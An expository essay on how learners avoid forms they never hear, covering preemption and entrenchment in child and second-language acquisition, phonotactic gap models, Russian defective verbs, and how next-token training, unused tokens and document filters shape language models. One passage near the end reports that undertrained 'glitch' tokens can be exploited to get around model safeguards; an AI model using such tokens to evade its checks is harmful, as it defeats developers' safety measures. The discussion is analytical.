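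A child who learned by preemption from this corpus would also learn false restrictions. Eighteen adjectives appeared in relative clauses but never before a noun. Only six of them resist that position; the other twelve, including *careful* and *annoying*, can be used there. Nine of the twelve a-adjectives in the corpus never appeared in a relative clause, so the child would have no reason to avoid using them before a noun. A larger corpus of 4.3 million words helped only a little. It added *asleep* to the three a-adjectives that preemption could rule out before a noun, but the child would still wrongly avoid eight ordinary adjectives there. Yang counted only relative clauses, and "the sleeping cat" could also preempt "the asleep cat." Still, anyone who thinks children learned this restriction by preemption has to explain where they heard enough of the competing phrases.

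Yang thinks the students in the experiments were applying what they already knew about English. Hearing "the pig that was ablim" made them surer that *ablim* was an a-adjective, and people also tend to repeat a sentence pattern they have just heard. English speakers usually join words of the same type with *and*, so describing the hamster as "ablim and proud" suggested that *ablim* was an ordinary adjective like *proud*.

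This last point would help to explain an awkward result. Students given the uninformative sentences put *ablim* and similar adjectives before the noun far more often than students who had no demonstration of a-adjectives (89 per cent against 62). If they had simply ignored those sentences, the two groups should have behaved alike. Boyd and Goldberg suggest instead that once students discounted the relative clauses, the demonstrations with the adjective before the noun stood out more. That would make students put every kind of adjective before the noun more often, as in fact happened. We can't tell these explanations apart from the experiments.

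Yang's own proposal relies on sentences that children do hear. A-adjectives behave like words of place, such as *here*, *out* and *over*, and like prepositional phrases. Nobody says "the here delivery" or "the in the jar marbles". All three kinds can also follow an intensifier such as *right*, *straight*, *wide* or *well*. People say "right here", "straight out of the house" and "wide awake", but they don't call a car "right new". In the larger corpus, Yang found *right here* and *right there* more than 3,000 times. Eight of the twelve a-adjectives also appeared with such an intensifier, whereas similar-sounding adjectives such as *amazing* and *allergic* never did. A child could notice the resemblance and conclude that *asleep*, like *here*, doesn't go before a noun.

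That leaves four a-adjectives that the child has never heard with such an intensifier. To decide whether they follow the others, Yang applies his Tolerance Principle. A rule that covers N items is productive, meaning that a learner will extend it to new items, only if the number of exceptions e satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The reasoning behind it is that exceptions slow down the processing of everything that follows the rule, so beyond a certain number the rule is no longer worth having. English has about 120 irregular verbs, for instance, and the rule that adds *-ed* can tolerate them if a speaker knows about 800 verbs in all.

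For the a-adjectives, N is 12 and ln 12 is about 2.48, so the rule holds with up to 12 / 2.48 = 4.8 exceptions. It would hold even if all four unheard cases were exceptions. But with seven attested words instead of eight, there would be five possible exceptions and the rule would fail. Yang notes that a simple majority vote would give the same result here, so his explanation of *asleep* doesn't depend on this exact formula.

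The children in Yang's data avoided the error early. In about 1.9 million words of speech from children whose average age was under three, he found roughly 2,300 uses of a-adjectives, and only one came before a noun ("alive things walk"). This suggests that the evidence children need is plentiful, although a child who never says "the asleep cat" may only be copying adults, without having concluded that the phrase is wrong.

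Yang's argument explains how the restriction on *here* and *out* extends to *asleep*, but not how a child learns that "the here delivery" is bad in the first place.

The Tolerance Principle suggests another way that learners could avoid an error. Yang holds that if a pattern has too many exceptions, learners memorise the examples they have heard and don't extend the pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child knows 50 verbs of giving and telling and has heard 30 of them in the order of "tell Bill the story". A rule for 50 verbs can have at most 50 / ln 50 = 12.8 exceptions. The other 20 verbs exceed that limit, so the child would use this order only with the 30 verbs already heard in it. The child would not use *donate* this way because no rule would extend the order to it, and would never need to decide that it is disallowed. Absence would still play a part, since the 20 verbs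 count as exceptions only because the child hasn't heard them in this order.

### Laughing the baby, in five languages

Most of the evidence on errors like "laugh the baby" comes from studies that ask children and adults how good various errors sound, then check whether the ratings correlate with how often each verb occurs in a corpus. Errors should sound worse the more often people use the verb in any construction if entrenchment is right, or in the competing construction if preemption is right.

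Early results seemed to favour entrenchment. In *The Roles of Verb Semantics, Entrenchment, and Morphophonology*, Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2012) studied errors of the *donate* type, such as "Marge pulled Homer the box". Five- and six-year-olds, nine- and ten-year-olds and adults all rated the errors worse when the verb was more frequent. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* reports a similar study of errors in several constructions, such as "Daddy giggled the baby". A verb's total frequency predicted the ratings of adults and of nine- and ten-year-olds, but its frequency in the closest competing construction ("Daddy made the baby giggle") did not.

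*Effects of both preemption and entrenchment in the retreat from verb overgeneralization* (Ambridge, Barak and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed five papers that had seemed to contradict one another. Earlier analyses had used a verb's raw frequency in the constructions that allow it. The new ones used the chi-square statistic, which compares observed with expected counts, to measure how strongly each verb was biased towards or against a construction. For errors in sentence patterns, almost every analysis that tested entrenchment or preemption alone found an effect. Analyses that included both could rarely separate their effects, because the two measures rose and fell together.

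*The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* reports a study of sentences like "Someone laughed the man" in English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and K'iche', a Mayan language. Speakers of the first four showed a combined effect of entrenchment and preemption at every age, but here too the researchers couldn't separate the two. The corpus for K'iche' was small, and its speakers showed an effect of preemption only sporadically.

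Words beginning with *un-* make it easier to separate entrenchment from preemption. English has *unfasten* but not *unsqueeze*. Learners might avoid *unsqueeze* because they have often heard *squeeze* (entrenchment) or because people say *release* instead (preemption). Since *release* is a different word, hearing it doesn't add to the count for *squeeze*, and the preempting uses are no longer a subset of the entrenching ones. Ambridge, Barak and colleagues reanalysed two studies of such words and ran a larger one with adults, in which they found separate effects of entrenchment and preemption. Their meta-analysis of all the studies also found both effects to be reliable, and preemption appeared to grow stronger with age.

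These ratings are the best evidence that entrenchment has an effect of its own, but they are correlations across words that differ in many ways besides frequency. Neither entrenchment nor preemption can explain every rating. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* reports that adults who are told that *tam* means to laugh in a particular manner reject "The funny clown tammed Lisa", although they have never encountered the verb before. They must be relying on its meaning. Ambridge, Barak and colleagues themselves doubt that entrenchment and preemption are separate mechanisms, and think both effects probably arise from learners' attempts to communicate meaning.

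### Languages made for the purpose

Researchers can separate the two kinds of evidence by inventing words and controlling what each learner hears. In a 1999 experiment that Boyd and Goldberg describe, Brooks and Tomasello taught six- and seven-year-olds an invented verb in sentences like "The cow is chamming". When asked what Ernie did to the cow, children who had also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham" were less than half as likely as the others to say that he "chammed the cow". Hearing an existing way to express this meaning had made them less likely to invent their own.

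The effect can spread from one verb to others. Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught people an artificial language with two constructions, one for strong effects and one for weak effects. In their second experiment, one of the six verbs appeared in the same construction for both kinds of effect, so learners repeatedly heard it where they might have expected the other construction. They became much more cautious with that verb and with the other verbs too, but they still chose constructions by meaning with new verbs.

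A poster by Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, compares the theories most directly. Eighty adults learned to speak like Freddie the frog, whose sentences consisted of a verb and one of two particles, *gos* and *kem*. Over 192 training trials, they heard *chila* ("bounce") 64 times, always with *gos*, *tombat* ("roll") 64 times, always with *kem*, and *coomo* ("drop") 32 times with each particle.

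Everyone received the same sentences in the same numbers. What differed was the meaning of the particles:

| Group | Meaning of *gos* | Meaning of *kem* |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | "He dropped the ball" | "He made the ball drop" |
| Entrenchment | "He dropped the ball" | "The ball dropped" |

Participants then rated new sentences, including "chila kem" and "panjol kem". In training, they had heard *chila* with the other particle but had not heard *panjol* at all. If they treated hearing *chila* with the other particle as evidence against "chila kem", they should rate it lower than "panjol kem".

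In the preemption group, hearing *chila* with the other particle lowered the rating. The results were about 139 times more likely if it had this effect than if it made no difference. In the entrenchment group, the results were about 11 times more likely if it made no difference. *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara et al., 2025) reports five such studies with adults and children. All five found preemption, none found entrenchment, and three found positive evidence that entrenchment had no effect.

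People in the entrenchment group had a good reason for not having heard "chila kem", because nothing they saw in training called for it. In that group it would have meant that a ball bounced by itself, and *chila* in training always described somebody bouncing a ball. They seem to have ignored a conspicuous absence only if we look at the particle counts alone. *Coomo* took both particles equally often, so a learner who expected *chila* to do the same would have expected about 32 of its 64 uses to be "chila kem". The preemption group, by contrast, saw 64 scenes that "chila kem" could have described, and heard "chila gos" every time.

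This is strong evidence that hearing a word in unrelated uses is not enough, at least in a short experiment. It is harder to reconcile with the ratings of *unsqueeze*, where plain uses of *squeeze* did seem to matter. One possible reason is that speakers have had years of exposure to *squeeze*, which no laboratory study can match. A very common word may also come up in many everyday situations where the missing form would have been useful, including some that researchers don't count as competition.

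### English speakers learning Spanish

Adults who learn a second language accept correct sentences long before they learn to reject incorrect ones. For example, learners of English find "Dan forced that Helen plays tennis" much more acceptable than native speakers do. In 2020 Tachihara and Goldberg had learners read the correct version just before they rated the incorrect one, and this made no difference to their ratings.

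Tachihara and Goldberg (2022) spread the exposure over three days in their next study, *Language learners' unacceptability judgments improve with repeated exposure to acceptable sentences*. They recruited students from Spanish classes at Princeton, and 61 finished the study and met its conditions. The study covered four common difficulties, including the choice between *ser* and *estar*, the two verbs for "to be", and whether an adjective goes before or after its noun. Each day, students read eight correct sentences illustrating two of the difficulties, mixed with eight unrelated sentences. Half the students practised one pair of difficulties and half the other. Nobody corrected them or showed them a mistake during those days.

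Afterwards, students rated incorrect sentences about 3.9 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 if they had read the correct alternatives. This improvement was modest compared with the gap before the exposure, when they had rated correct sentences about 24 points higher than incorrect ones. As Tachihara and Goldberg had predicted, the effect was clear only among intermediate students, who lowered their ratings by about 6 points. Advanced students already judged the sentences much as native speakers do. Beginners probably didn't know enough Spanish for the incorrect form to come to mind as an alternative to the correct one. *Learning Unacceptability* (2025), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern.

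Students didn't slow down at the errors while reading, either before or after the three days, so the change appeared only in their deliberate judgments. The study can't separate the effect of the repetition from that of the nights of sleep in between. It does show that adults can learn from correct sentences alone that other sentences are less acceptable, although a drop of a few points is much weaker than treating a sentence as forbidden.

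### The condition that preemption needs

Preemption works only if the learner encounters a situation that calls for a certain meaning, expects one form, hears another, and has no other explanation for the speaker's choice. The entrenchment group never encountered a situation that called for "chila kem". Beginners in Spanish may have encountered the right situations without expecting the wrong form. The students who heard about the proud hamster could attribute the word order to the phrase "proud of himself". The text without chess openings is most like the case of *chila*, because it has few situations that call for the name of an opening and nothing used in place of the name.

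## Missing sound patterns and missing word forms

Preemption cannot explain why English speakers reject *bnick* as a possible word, because the string has no meaning that another word could express instead. In *Some controversial questions in phonological theory* (1965), Chomsky and Halle compared *bnick*, a systematic gap in English, with the real word *brick* and with *blick*, an accidental gap that sounds as though it could be a word.

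More than one rule fits what a learner of English hears. Hayes and Wilson (2008), in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, repeat two that Chomsky and Halle discussed. The first allows only *r* between an initial *b* and *-ick*. The second allows only *l* or *r* between an initial stop (such as *p*, *b*, *t*, *d*, *k* or *g*) and a vowel. Both allow *brick* and rule out *bnick*, but only the first rules out *blick*. Learners end up with something like the second, although nobody corrects them.

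### Counting over classes of sounds

A learner can't infer much from counting individual combinations. Suppose someone learning an invented language knows 1,000 words that begin with two consonants. Fifty of them start with *b*, and 40 have *n* in second place. If consonants combined freely, the learner should know 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 words in *bn-*. Ten words start with *g* and 200 have *l* in second place, so there should also be two words in *gl-*. The learner knows none of either. With an expected count of two, the chance of finding none is about one in seven, so neither gap is strong evidence that the combination is forbidden, and the counts give no reason to treat the two gaps differently.

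They stop looking alike once the learner groups the sounds into classes:

| Combination | Expected words | Observed words |
|---|---|---|
| *b* + *n* | 2 | 0 |
| *g* + *l* | 2 | 0 |
| Any stop + any nasal (*m*, *n*) | 60 | 0 |
| Any stop + *l* or *r* | 300 | 410 |

*Bn-* belongs to a large block of combinations that are all missing, and the chance of finding none of 60 expected words is less than one in 10^26. *Gl-* is the only combination missing from an otherwise well-filled block, and *g* is a rare sound anyway.

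Hayes and Wilson turned this kind of comparison into a working model. The model receives a list of words and a description of each sound (whether it is a nasal, whether the lips make it, and so on), but no examples of bad words. It builds constraints over classes of sounds, such as "no stop before a nasal", and gives each one a weight *w*. A word's score is the sum of the weights of the constraints it breaks, and its probability falls as the score rises:

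score = w₁ × (violations of constraint 1) + w₂ × (violations of constraint 2) + …

probability ∝ e^(−score)

The model adds constraints one at a time. It selects constraints that real words break much less often than the existing constraints predict, with priority to short ones that cover broad classes. It also adjusts the ratio of actual to predicted violations when evidence is thin. Zero violations count as a ratio of 0.22 if 10 were predicted, but 0.002 if 1,000 were predicted. After each addition, the model resets all the weights to make the known words as probable as possible. This is mathematically equivalent to keeping the probabilities as random as the constraints permit, which is the "maximum entropy" of the title.

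Without the preference for broad classes, the model could overfit its training data. A grammar that banned every unheard word would make the known words even more probable, but it would also ban *blick*.

The model learned 23 constraints from the consonants that begin English words. The combination *bn* breaks three of them, with weights of 5.91, 4.96 and 2.97, while *bl* breaks none. This makes *bn* at least a million times less probable than *bl*. Hayes and Wilson compared the model with a 1966 experiment in which 33 seventh-grade students said whether invented syllables could be English words. The model's predictions correlated with the share of "yes" answers at 0.946. When Hayes and Wilson removed the sound classes, so that the model could only count individual sounds, the correlation fell to 0.885.

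The model also scores some absences as less serious than others. No English word begins with *stw*, and some linguists call this an accidental gap. Of all the combinations missing from the training data, *stw* received the mildest score, 3.76, compared with 21.81 for *rt*. Since *tw* is itself uncommon, a learner wouldn't expect many words beginning with *stw*.

### Quechua, where most legal sequences are missing

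South Bolivian Quechua is a harder test because its vocabulary has far more accidental gaps of the relevant kind. The vowels *e* and *o* occur only near a uvular stop, a consonant like *k* but further back in the mouth, and *i* and *u* occur elsewhere. To learn that *e* is wrong away from uvulars, a learner must check the sounds on both sides of it, so it has to track three-sound sequences.

There are many such sequences and few words. Wilson and Gallagher (2016), in *Beyond bigrams for surface-based phonotactic models*, used about 1,100 native roots. More than half of the three-sound sequences in these roots occurred only once. Over 140 vowel-consonant-vowel sequences, including *ini* and *uni*, never occurred, although they break no known restriction.

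Wilson and Gallagher trained two models on roots and inflected words. One was a version of the Hayes and Wilson model, which uses constraints on classes of sounds and adds a constraint only if chance poorly explains a gap. The other used individual sounds and in effect banned every sequence of up to three sounds that was absent from its training data. The table gives the percentage of forms that each model accepted.

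| Test forms | Model using classes | Model using individual sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real words held back from training | 99.9 | 95–96 |
| Other legal forms | 100 | 55–57 |
| Illegal forms | 0 | 0 |

The second model rejected all the illegal forms, but it also rejected nearly half of the legal ones. A test that used only illegal forms would not have revealed this fault, because both models would have scored perfectly.

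Even with classes, the learner has to count the right combinations of sounds. Quechua has consonants called ejectives, which speakers make with a sharp release of air while the throat is closed. An ejective can't follow another stop in the same root, however far apart they are, so *kap'i* and *kamip'a* are both impossible. A learner that looks only at three neighbouring sounds will detect the problem in *kap'i* but not in *kamip'a*. Gouskova and Gallagher (2019), in *Inducing nonlocal constraints from baseline phonotactics*, built a model that can detect both. When it finds a restriction on two sounds that holds whatever comes between them, it recounts using only the relevant class of sounds. They also point out that the simple ratio of observed to expected counts can exaggerate a prohibition, because a sound that is barred from some positions for another reason will be missing from many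 combinations that are not themselves prohibited.

### Which gaps speakers take notice of

A model can find gaps that mean nothing to the people who speak the language. Hayes and Wilson's model of Wargamay, an Australian language, learned 100 constraints, of which 43 covered everything in the published description of the language's sound patterns. The other 57 had no counterpart in that description and were mostly complicated and odd, although 28 had no exceptions. Hayes and Wilson could not ask speakers, so they left open whether these were real restrictions or coincidences to which the model gave too much weight.

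Whamit!'s *Phonology Circle 9/26* (2011), a linguistics newsletter notice, describes a talk in which Gillian Gallagher used a repetition task to show that Quechua speakers are aware of the limits on ejectives. In English, few if any words have the middle consonant of *vision* before a stressed vowel that is followed by a consonant such as *t* or *s*. The Hayes and Wilson model identifies this as a systematic gap. But when Bruce Hayes and James White tested English speakers on invented words in 2013, the restriction affected their judgments less than restrictions that make words easier to say or hear did.

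So people don't seem to give every reliable gap the weight that its statistics would justify. The obvious candidate for an explanation is a preference for phonetically sensible patterns. This preference needn't be innate. Hayes and Wilson suggest that learners could get it from experiencing which sounds are hard to pronounce or tell apart.

The preference can't be absolute either. Gallagher (2019), in *Phonotactic knowledge and phonetically unnatural classes*, describes a class of sounds that plays a part in Quechua's sound patterns even though there is no phonetic reason to group them. It involves the plain uvular *q*, which speakers often pronounce as a voiced sound like a French *r*. Learners must have formed this class by noticing how the sounds behave.

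Researchers still dispute how much of this belongs in a speaker's grammar. Payne (2024), in *Marginal Sequences & Phonotactic Learning*, contrasts a "maximal" view, on which any true statistical generalisation about the vocabulary can count, with a "minimal" one. The two sorts of gap aren't always easy to tell apart in the vocabulary. In Mandarin, many combinations of syllable and tone are missing for no known reason. Jin, Wang and Lu (2023), in *Identifying generalizable knowledge from the distribution of tonotactic accidental gaps in Mandarin*, found that these supposedly accidental gaps are unevenly spread, with more than expected in the rising and falling-rising tones and fewer in the other two.

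### Russian verbs with no word for "I will"

*Bnick* is missing along with a whole class of similar words. In Russian, some verbs are missing particular forms, though their other forms are in ordinary use. *Posadit'* means "to plant", and "I will plant" is *posažu*. By the same pattern, *pobedit'*, "to win", should give *pobežu* for "I will win", but dictionaries and grammars list the form as missing.

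Daland, Sims and Pierrehumbert (2007), in *Much ado about nothing*, collected 96 such verbs from nine dictionaries and grammars, then checked whether Russians avoid the forms in practice. In a corpus of 77.6 million words, they looked at verbs used more than 36 times in the present or future. The "I" form typically made up about 13 per cent of these uses, but for 56 verbs it made up less than 2 per cent, and these verbs formed a separate cluster near zero. At the typical rate, even the least common verb in the sample would have had about five "I" forms, so chance alone is a poor explanation for so many near-zeros.

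The gaps are most common in verbs whose stem ends in a consonant like *d*, *t*, *s* or *z*, which changes in the "I" form, as *d* becomes *ž* in *posažu*. About 10 per cent of these verbs had a gap, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The gaps arose between the middle of the nineteenth century and the early twentieth, when some verbs had unusual consonant changes that the language later lost. But today the regular change applies automatically, according to Daland and colleagues, so the grammar should now allow *pobežu*.

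They propose that the gaps survive because each generation notices that people don't use these forms. To test the idea, they simulated ten generations of speakers. Each generation had 50 adults, who produced 100,000 verb forms apiece, and each child heard about a million of them. For every verb, the child estimated how often it occurs in each of six forms ("I", "you", "she" and so on), then grew up and spoke accordingly. The estimate for the "I" form is a weighted average:

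estimate = (β × share in other verbs + n × share heard for this verb) / (β + n)

Here *n* is the number of times the child has heard the verb, and β is how strongly other verbs influence the child's estimate. Suppose β is 6.25, the highest value the researchers tried, and other verbs appear in the "I" form 13.3 per cent of the time. A child who has heard a verb 10 times, never in the "I" form, will estimate that it takes that form 5.1 per cent of the time and so will begin to fill the gap. After 100 such uses, the estimate is only 0.8 per cent and the gap remains.

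Without influence from other verbs, a gap lasted 6.3 generations on average, but new gaps appeared in all six forms, and speakers could never produce a form they had not heard. When the child compared each verb with 30 others chosen at random, raising β from 0.05 to 1.25 shortened gaps from 5.0 generations to 1.9. Giving more weight to verbs with similar final consonants made gaps last longer (5.8 and 3.1 generations at the same two settings) and let them spread to verbs that sounded alike. This resembles what happened in Russian, at least in the short run, but every gap in the model eventually disappears.

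### Wrong, or merely uncertain?

The most popular rival explanation is that speakers avoid a form when they can't decide what it should be. Adam Albright proposed this in 2003 for Spanish verbs such as *abolir*, "to abolish". Some Spanish verbs change their vowel in the "I" form and others don't, so a speaker may hesitate between *abuelo* and *abolo* and say neither. Daland and colleagues object that people usually use both forms when two patterns are evenly matched, and that the Russian gaps have persisted after the competition that may have caused them ended.

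Yang also blames the lack of a usable rule. When no pattern satisfies his Tolerance Principle, speakers can't supply a form they haven't heard. He argues that counts of missing forms can't explain why every candidate for the past participle of *stride* (*has stridden*, *has strided*, *has strode*) sounds bad to English speakers. To explain the Russian gaps this way, one would have to show that learners don't treat the change from *d* to *ž* as a general rule, which Daland and colleagues assume. In *Slavic Morphology*, a later review that covers these gaps, Sims (2017) broadly sides with theories that draw on the statistics of the vocabulary and credits them with progress on patterns that unexpectedly fail to extend.

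Another linguist, Richard Hudson, had argued that non-use is too simple an explanation for such gaps. English speakers don't say *amn't*, but they can easily imagine using many other word forms that perhaps nobody has ever said. Daland and colleagues reply that having no information about a word is different from having information that people don't use it. Someone who meets a new verb will happily supply its "I" form, but someone who has heard *pobedit'* ("to win") hundreds of times, and never in the "I" form, has evidence that people don't use that form.

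This explanation applies entrenchment to word forms. If it is right, this is the closest human case to learning avoidance from absence alone. Entrenchment may work here, though it failed with *chila*, because Russians constantly have reason to talk about themselves and can learn from nearly every other verb how often to expect the form.

The simulation doesn't establish that Russians learn this way, because its assumptions build in much of the result. Its speakers always know the correct form and choose how often to say it by copying what they heard, regardless of what they might want to say. It also leaves out other wordings. A Russian who expects to win can say "I will gain a victory", and hearing that phrase could preempt *pobežu* in the ordinary way. Real speakers also have evidence besides absence. Reference books list the missing forms, and Daland and colleagues suspect that avoiding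 them is partly a mark of education, so some Russians have probably learned about the gap from a teacher.

The model also can't represent a form as *wrong*. It represents a gap only as a very low probability, on the same scale as every other verb form. Corpus counts have the same limitation, since a Russian speaker who thinks *pobežu* is incorrect and one who can't choose between *pobežu* and *pobeždu* will both avoid the word. Telling them apart would require asking people to produce the form and then judge it. If they all produced *pobežu* without hesitation and still rejected it, uncertainty could not be the reason.

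Newer verbs make absence alone an even less likely explanation. *Pylesosit'*, "to vacuum", also lacks an "I" form, although it entered the language too recently to have inherited the gap from the old consonant changes. When the verb was new, nobody had heard it often enough to notice that the form was missing, so the first people to avoid it must have had some other reason, such as the verb's resemblance to others with gaps, or doubt about how the form should sound.

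## How next-word training treats what never occurs

In the simulation of Russian verbs, a missing form was just a form with a very low probability. Pretraining a language model also produces only probabilities, and the arithmetic is simple enough that we can trace how each absence affects them.

### What one update does

At each position in the text, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities q. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is small if the token that actually came, c, had a high probability:

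qᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

loss = −log q_c = log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …) − z_c

The gradient on a score is the rate at which the loss changes when that score rises. The logarithm of the sum contributes qᵢ. The last term contributes −1 for the token that came and nothing for the others:

gradient on zᵢ = qᵢ − 1 for the token that came, and qᵢ for every other token

Training subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each score, which raises the score of the token that came next and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its predicted probability.

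Suppose the context is "He", the vocabulary has only three tokens, all the scores start at zero and the multiple is 1. The text contains "He is" and "He was" in turn, and never "He am":

| Update | Token that came | P(*is*) | P(*was*) | P(*am*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | *is* | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | *was* | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 3 | *is* | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
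| 4 | *was* | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

After the first update, *was* and *am* have the same probability, although only *was* is grammatical here, because nothing in that update distinguishes them. Their probabilities diverge only because *was* appears in later examples and its probability recovers, while *am* never appears.

The push on *am* weakens as the word's probability falls. If *is* and *was* keep alternating, the probability of *am* will be about 0.0007 after 1,000 updates and about 0.00007 after 10,000. It therefore falls roughly as one over the number of updates, as an estimate of a frequency would. The Bayesian learner's doubt shrank far faster, as e^(−λ), because that learner was testing a hypothesis about a rule by comparing "allowed" with "not allowed".

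Next-word training never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, even if the token never follows a given context in the training data. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, points out that softmax gives every token a positive probability as long as the weights are finite. Further training can push the absent token's probability towards zero, but only by making the weights grow without limit.

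### Contexts that never occur

This happens because "He" occurs in the text. Thrampoulidis writes the training loss as a sum over the distinct contexts in the data, each weighted by how often it occurs. A context that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the loss has no term for what should follow it.

The model still gives probabilities there, because it doesn't store scores context by context. It turns each context into a list of numbers, h, and computes the score of a token by multiplying h with a list of weights belonging to that token. An update after one context changes those weights, and so changes the token's score after every context with a similar h. If "He" and "She" have a similarity of 0.9 (on a scale where identical contexts have 1), the first update in the table, which lowers the score of *am* after "He" by 0.33, also lowers it by 0.30 after "She". If "He" and "I" have a similarity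 of 0.2, *am* loses 0.07 after "I" as well. That is a mistake, but "I am" is common and soon corrects it. Where a context never occurs, no later text corrects whatever has spread to it. (In a real model, training adjusts h too, which makes the spreading harder to predict.)

This borrowed behaviour is often good, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traces it to particular sentences. For 15 points of grammar, the study sets aside every sentence that shows the construction directly and picks out the 60,000 remaining sentences with the most influence on it. In all five models tested, retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than leaving out a comparable random group. Borrowing can also make errors more likely. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) found that sentences like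 "made me laugh" tended to make "laughed me" more probable, whereas preemption predicts the opposite.

A model needs a way to handle word combinations it has never seen, because almost all possible combinations are missing from its training data. Shakespeare's works contain about 300,000 different pairs of neighbouring words, out of the 844 million that his vocabulary of 29,066 words allows, according to teaching slides from Wellesley College. A model that only counted pairs would give a probability of zero to the other 99.96 per cent, and to any new text containing one of them.

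In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) studied what models predict after text that shouldn't occur, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They also trained small models on invented languages with strict rules, and then added a symbol that the rules made impossible at that point. The models' next prediction was close to a blend of what usually follows the last word and what usually comes at that stage of the sentence regardless of the last word, and neither part reflects that the context is illegal.

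For neural networks more generally, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Whether this default is safe depends on what was common in training.

### Tokens that training never uses

Some tokens provide an unusually clean test because they are missing both as continuations and as contexts. Developers usually build the list of tokens from a separate, smaller body of text, so a few tokens, such as the famous *SolidGoldMagikarp*, hardly ever appear in the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains how training affects them. Training lowers their scores as possible outputs a little at every step, until they are very low. They get no gradient as inputs, so in models that keep separate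 weights for reading and producing tokens, the weights for reading an unused token stay near their starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training procedure shrinks all weights slightly.

The model therefore almost never produces such a token, even when given a pattern that would make it repeat any normal one. But if a user types the token, the model may produce invented or garbled text. Land and Bartolo add that people could exploit these tokens to get around a model's safeguards. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) likewise lists outputs that violate the developer's policy among the tokens' effects. A prohibition would have made the model more careful when it read the token, but total absence left it unprepared to read the token at all, as well as unlikely to produce it.

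The mismatch between the two bodies of text does seem to be the cause. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in each model. They confirmed 200 of 999 in GPT-J, which uses a token list made for another model, and 10 of 993 in GPT-NeoX, whose token list and training used the same data.

### What a document filter takes away

A filter that drops whole documents mostly creates missing contexts. A page on chess openings might say "Black begins the Sicilian Defence by moving a pawn to c5". Dropping the page removes both "c5" and the words before it, so the model isn't trained to predict a different continuation of those words, which would lower the probability of "c5". Its prediction instead depends on similar text, such as explanations of the rules or accounts of other games.

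Filtering single tokens may leave the question in the training data, but in both versions that Rathi and Radford tested, training skips the loss at the filtered positions. If "c5" is filtered, training at that position doesn't push the model towards or away from it, because no other token replaces it as the target.

The exception is harmless text that raises the question without answering it. Suppose someone on a forum asks how Black starts the Sicilian, and the only reply is "Look it up in any opening book". A filter that removes pages containing moves would keep this one. The reply starts with "Look" where it could have started with "c5", so the training update lowers the probability of "c5" there, along with that of every other word except "Look".

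Even so, this teaches the model little about the missing answer. Training pushes down each absent token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. A model that has not been trained on text about openings is unlikely to give "c5" a higher probability than the wrong moves, so they all go down together. Training raises the probability of the reply that people actually gave, so the model learns to recommend a book. If the surviving replies said "I'm not allowed to tell you that", the model would learn to say so too, but from examples of refusal and not from the absence of the answer.

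### Children who say "mouses"

Psychologists had a rule of this kind long before language models. Rescorla and Wagner proposed it in 1972 to explain how animals learn, and Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013), in *Error and expectation in language learning*, applied it to children who say "mouses". Each cue, such as seeing several things at once, supports each word with some strength V. Let "total" be the combined support for a word from all the cues present. After each event, the support from a cue changes as follows:

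| Event | Change in V |
|---|---|
| The cue is present and the word comes | rate × (1 − total) |
| The cue is present and the word does not come | rate × (0 − total) |
| The cue is absent | 0 |

The second row is a missing continuation and the third a missing context. If the sight of several animals supports *mice* with a strength of 0.2, and a child sees several rats and hears "rats", the link to *mice* weakens by 0.2 times the learning rate. The child thus learns that *mice* goes with mice and not with groups in general. Four cues are present whenever someone talks about mice (things, several things, something mouse-like, several mice). Successful predictions alone could never separate them, but the first three cues also appear on occasions when the word *mice* doesn't follow, which weakens their links to it.

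The same rule predicts that regular plurals have opposite effects early and late in learning. Early on, each one strengthens the link between "several things" and a final *-s* so quickly that "mouses" becomes more likely. Later that link stops growing, and more regular plurals mainly weaken the misleading cues, which makes "mice" more likely.

Ramscar and colleagues tested this on 38 four-year-olds and 40 six-year-olds. The children named pictures of six things with irregular plurals and six with regular ones. Some then looked at more pictures of regular things, such as rats and dolls, and said only whether a puppet had seen things with that name before. The others did a similar task with colours. All the children then named the first pictures again. Among those who had seen the extra regular things, the six-year-olds' errors fell from 2.25 to 1.5 out of six, while the four-year-olds' rose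 from 2.54 to 3.27. Errors changed little among the children who did the colour task.

Nobody had said "mice" or "mouses" to the children in between, so the change must have spread from other words. The rise among the four-year-olds is the weaker result. Its reported test (t = 1.76, about 15 children) gives a one-sided p of about 0.05, not the paper's "p < 0.02", although a second way of scoring the answers showed a clearer effect.

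A child has an advantage over a model that learns only from text, because seeing several mice on the kitchen floor provides a context for *mice* whatever anyone says, if anything. The model gets a context only if somebody wrote it down and the filter kept it.

### Facts that appear once

Training a model only on true statements doesn't teach it to avoid false ones, so lowered probabilities aren't enough to mark what is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace these errors to the difficulty of distinguishing valid statements from invalid ones. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above a certain threshold. Apart from some correction terms, the share of errors in what the model generates is at least twice the share of statements misclassified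 in this test.

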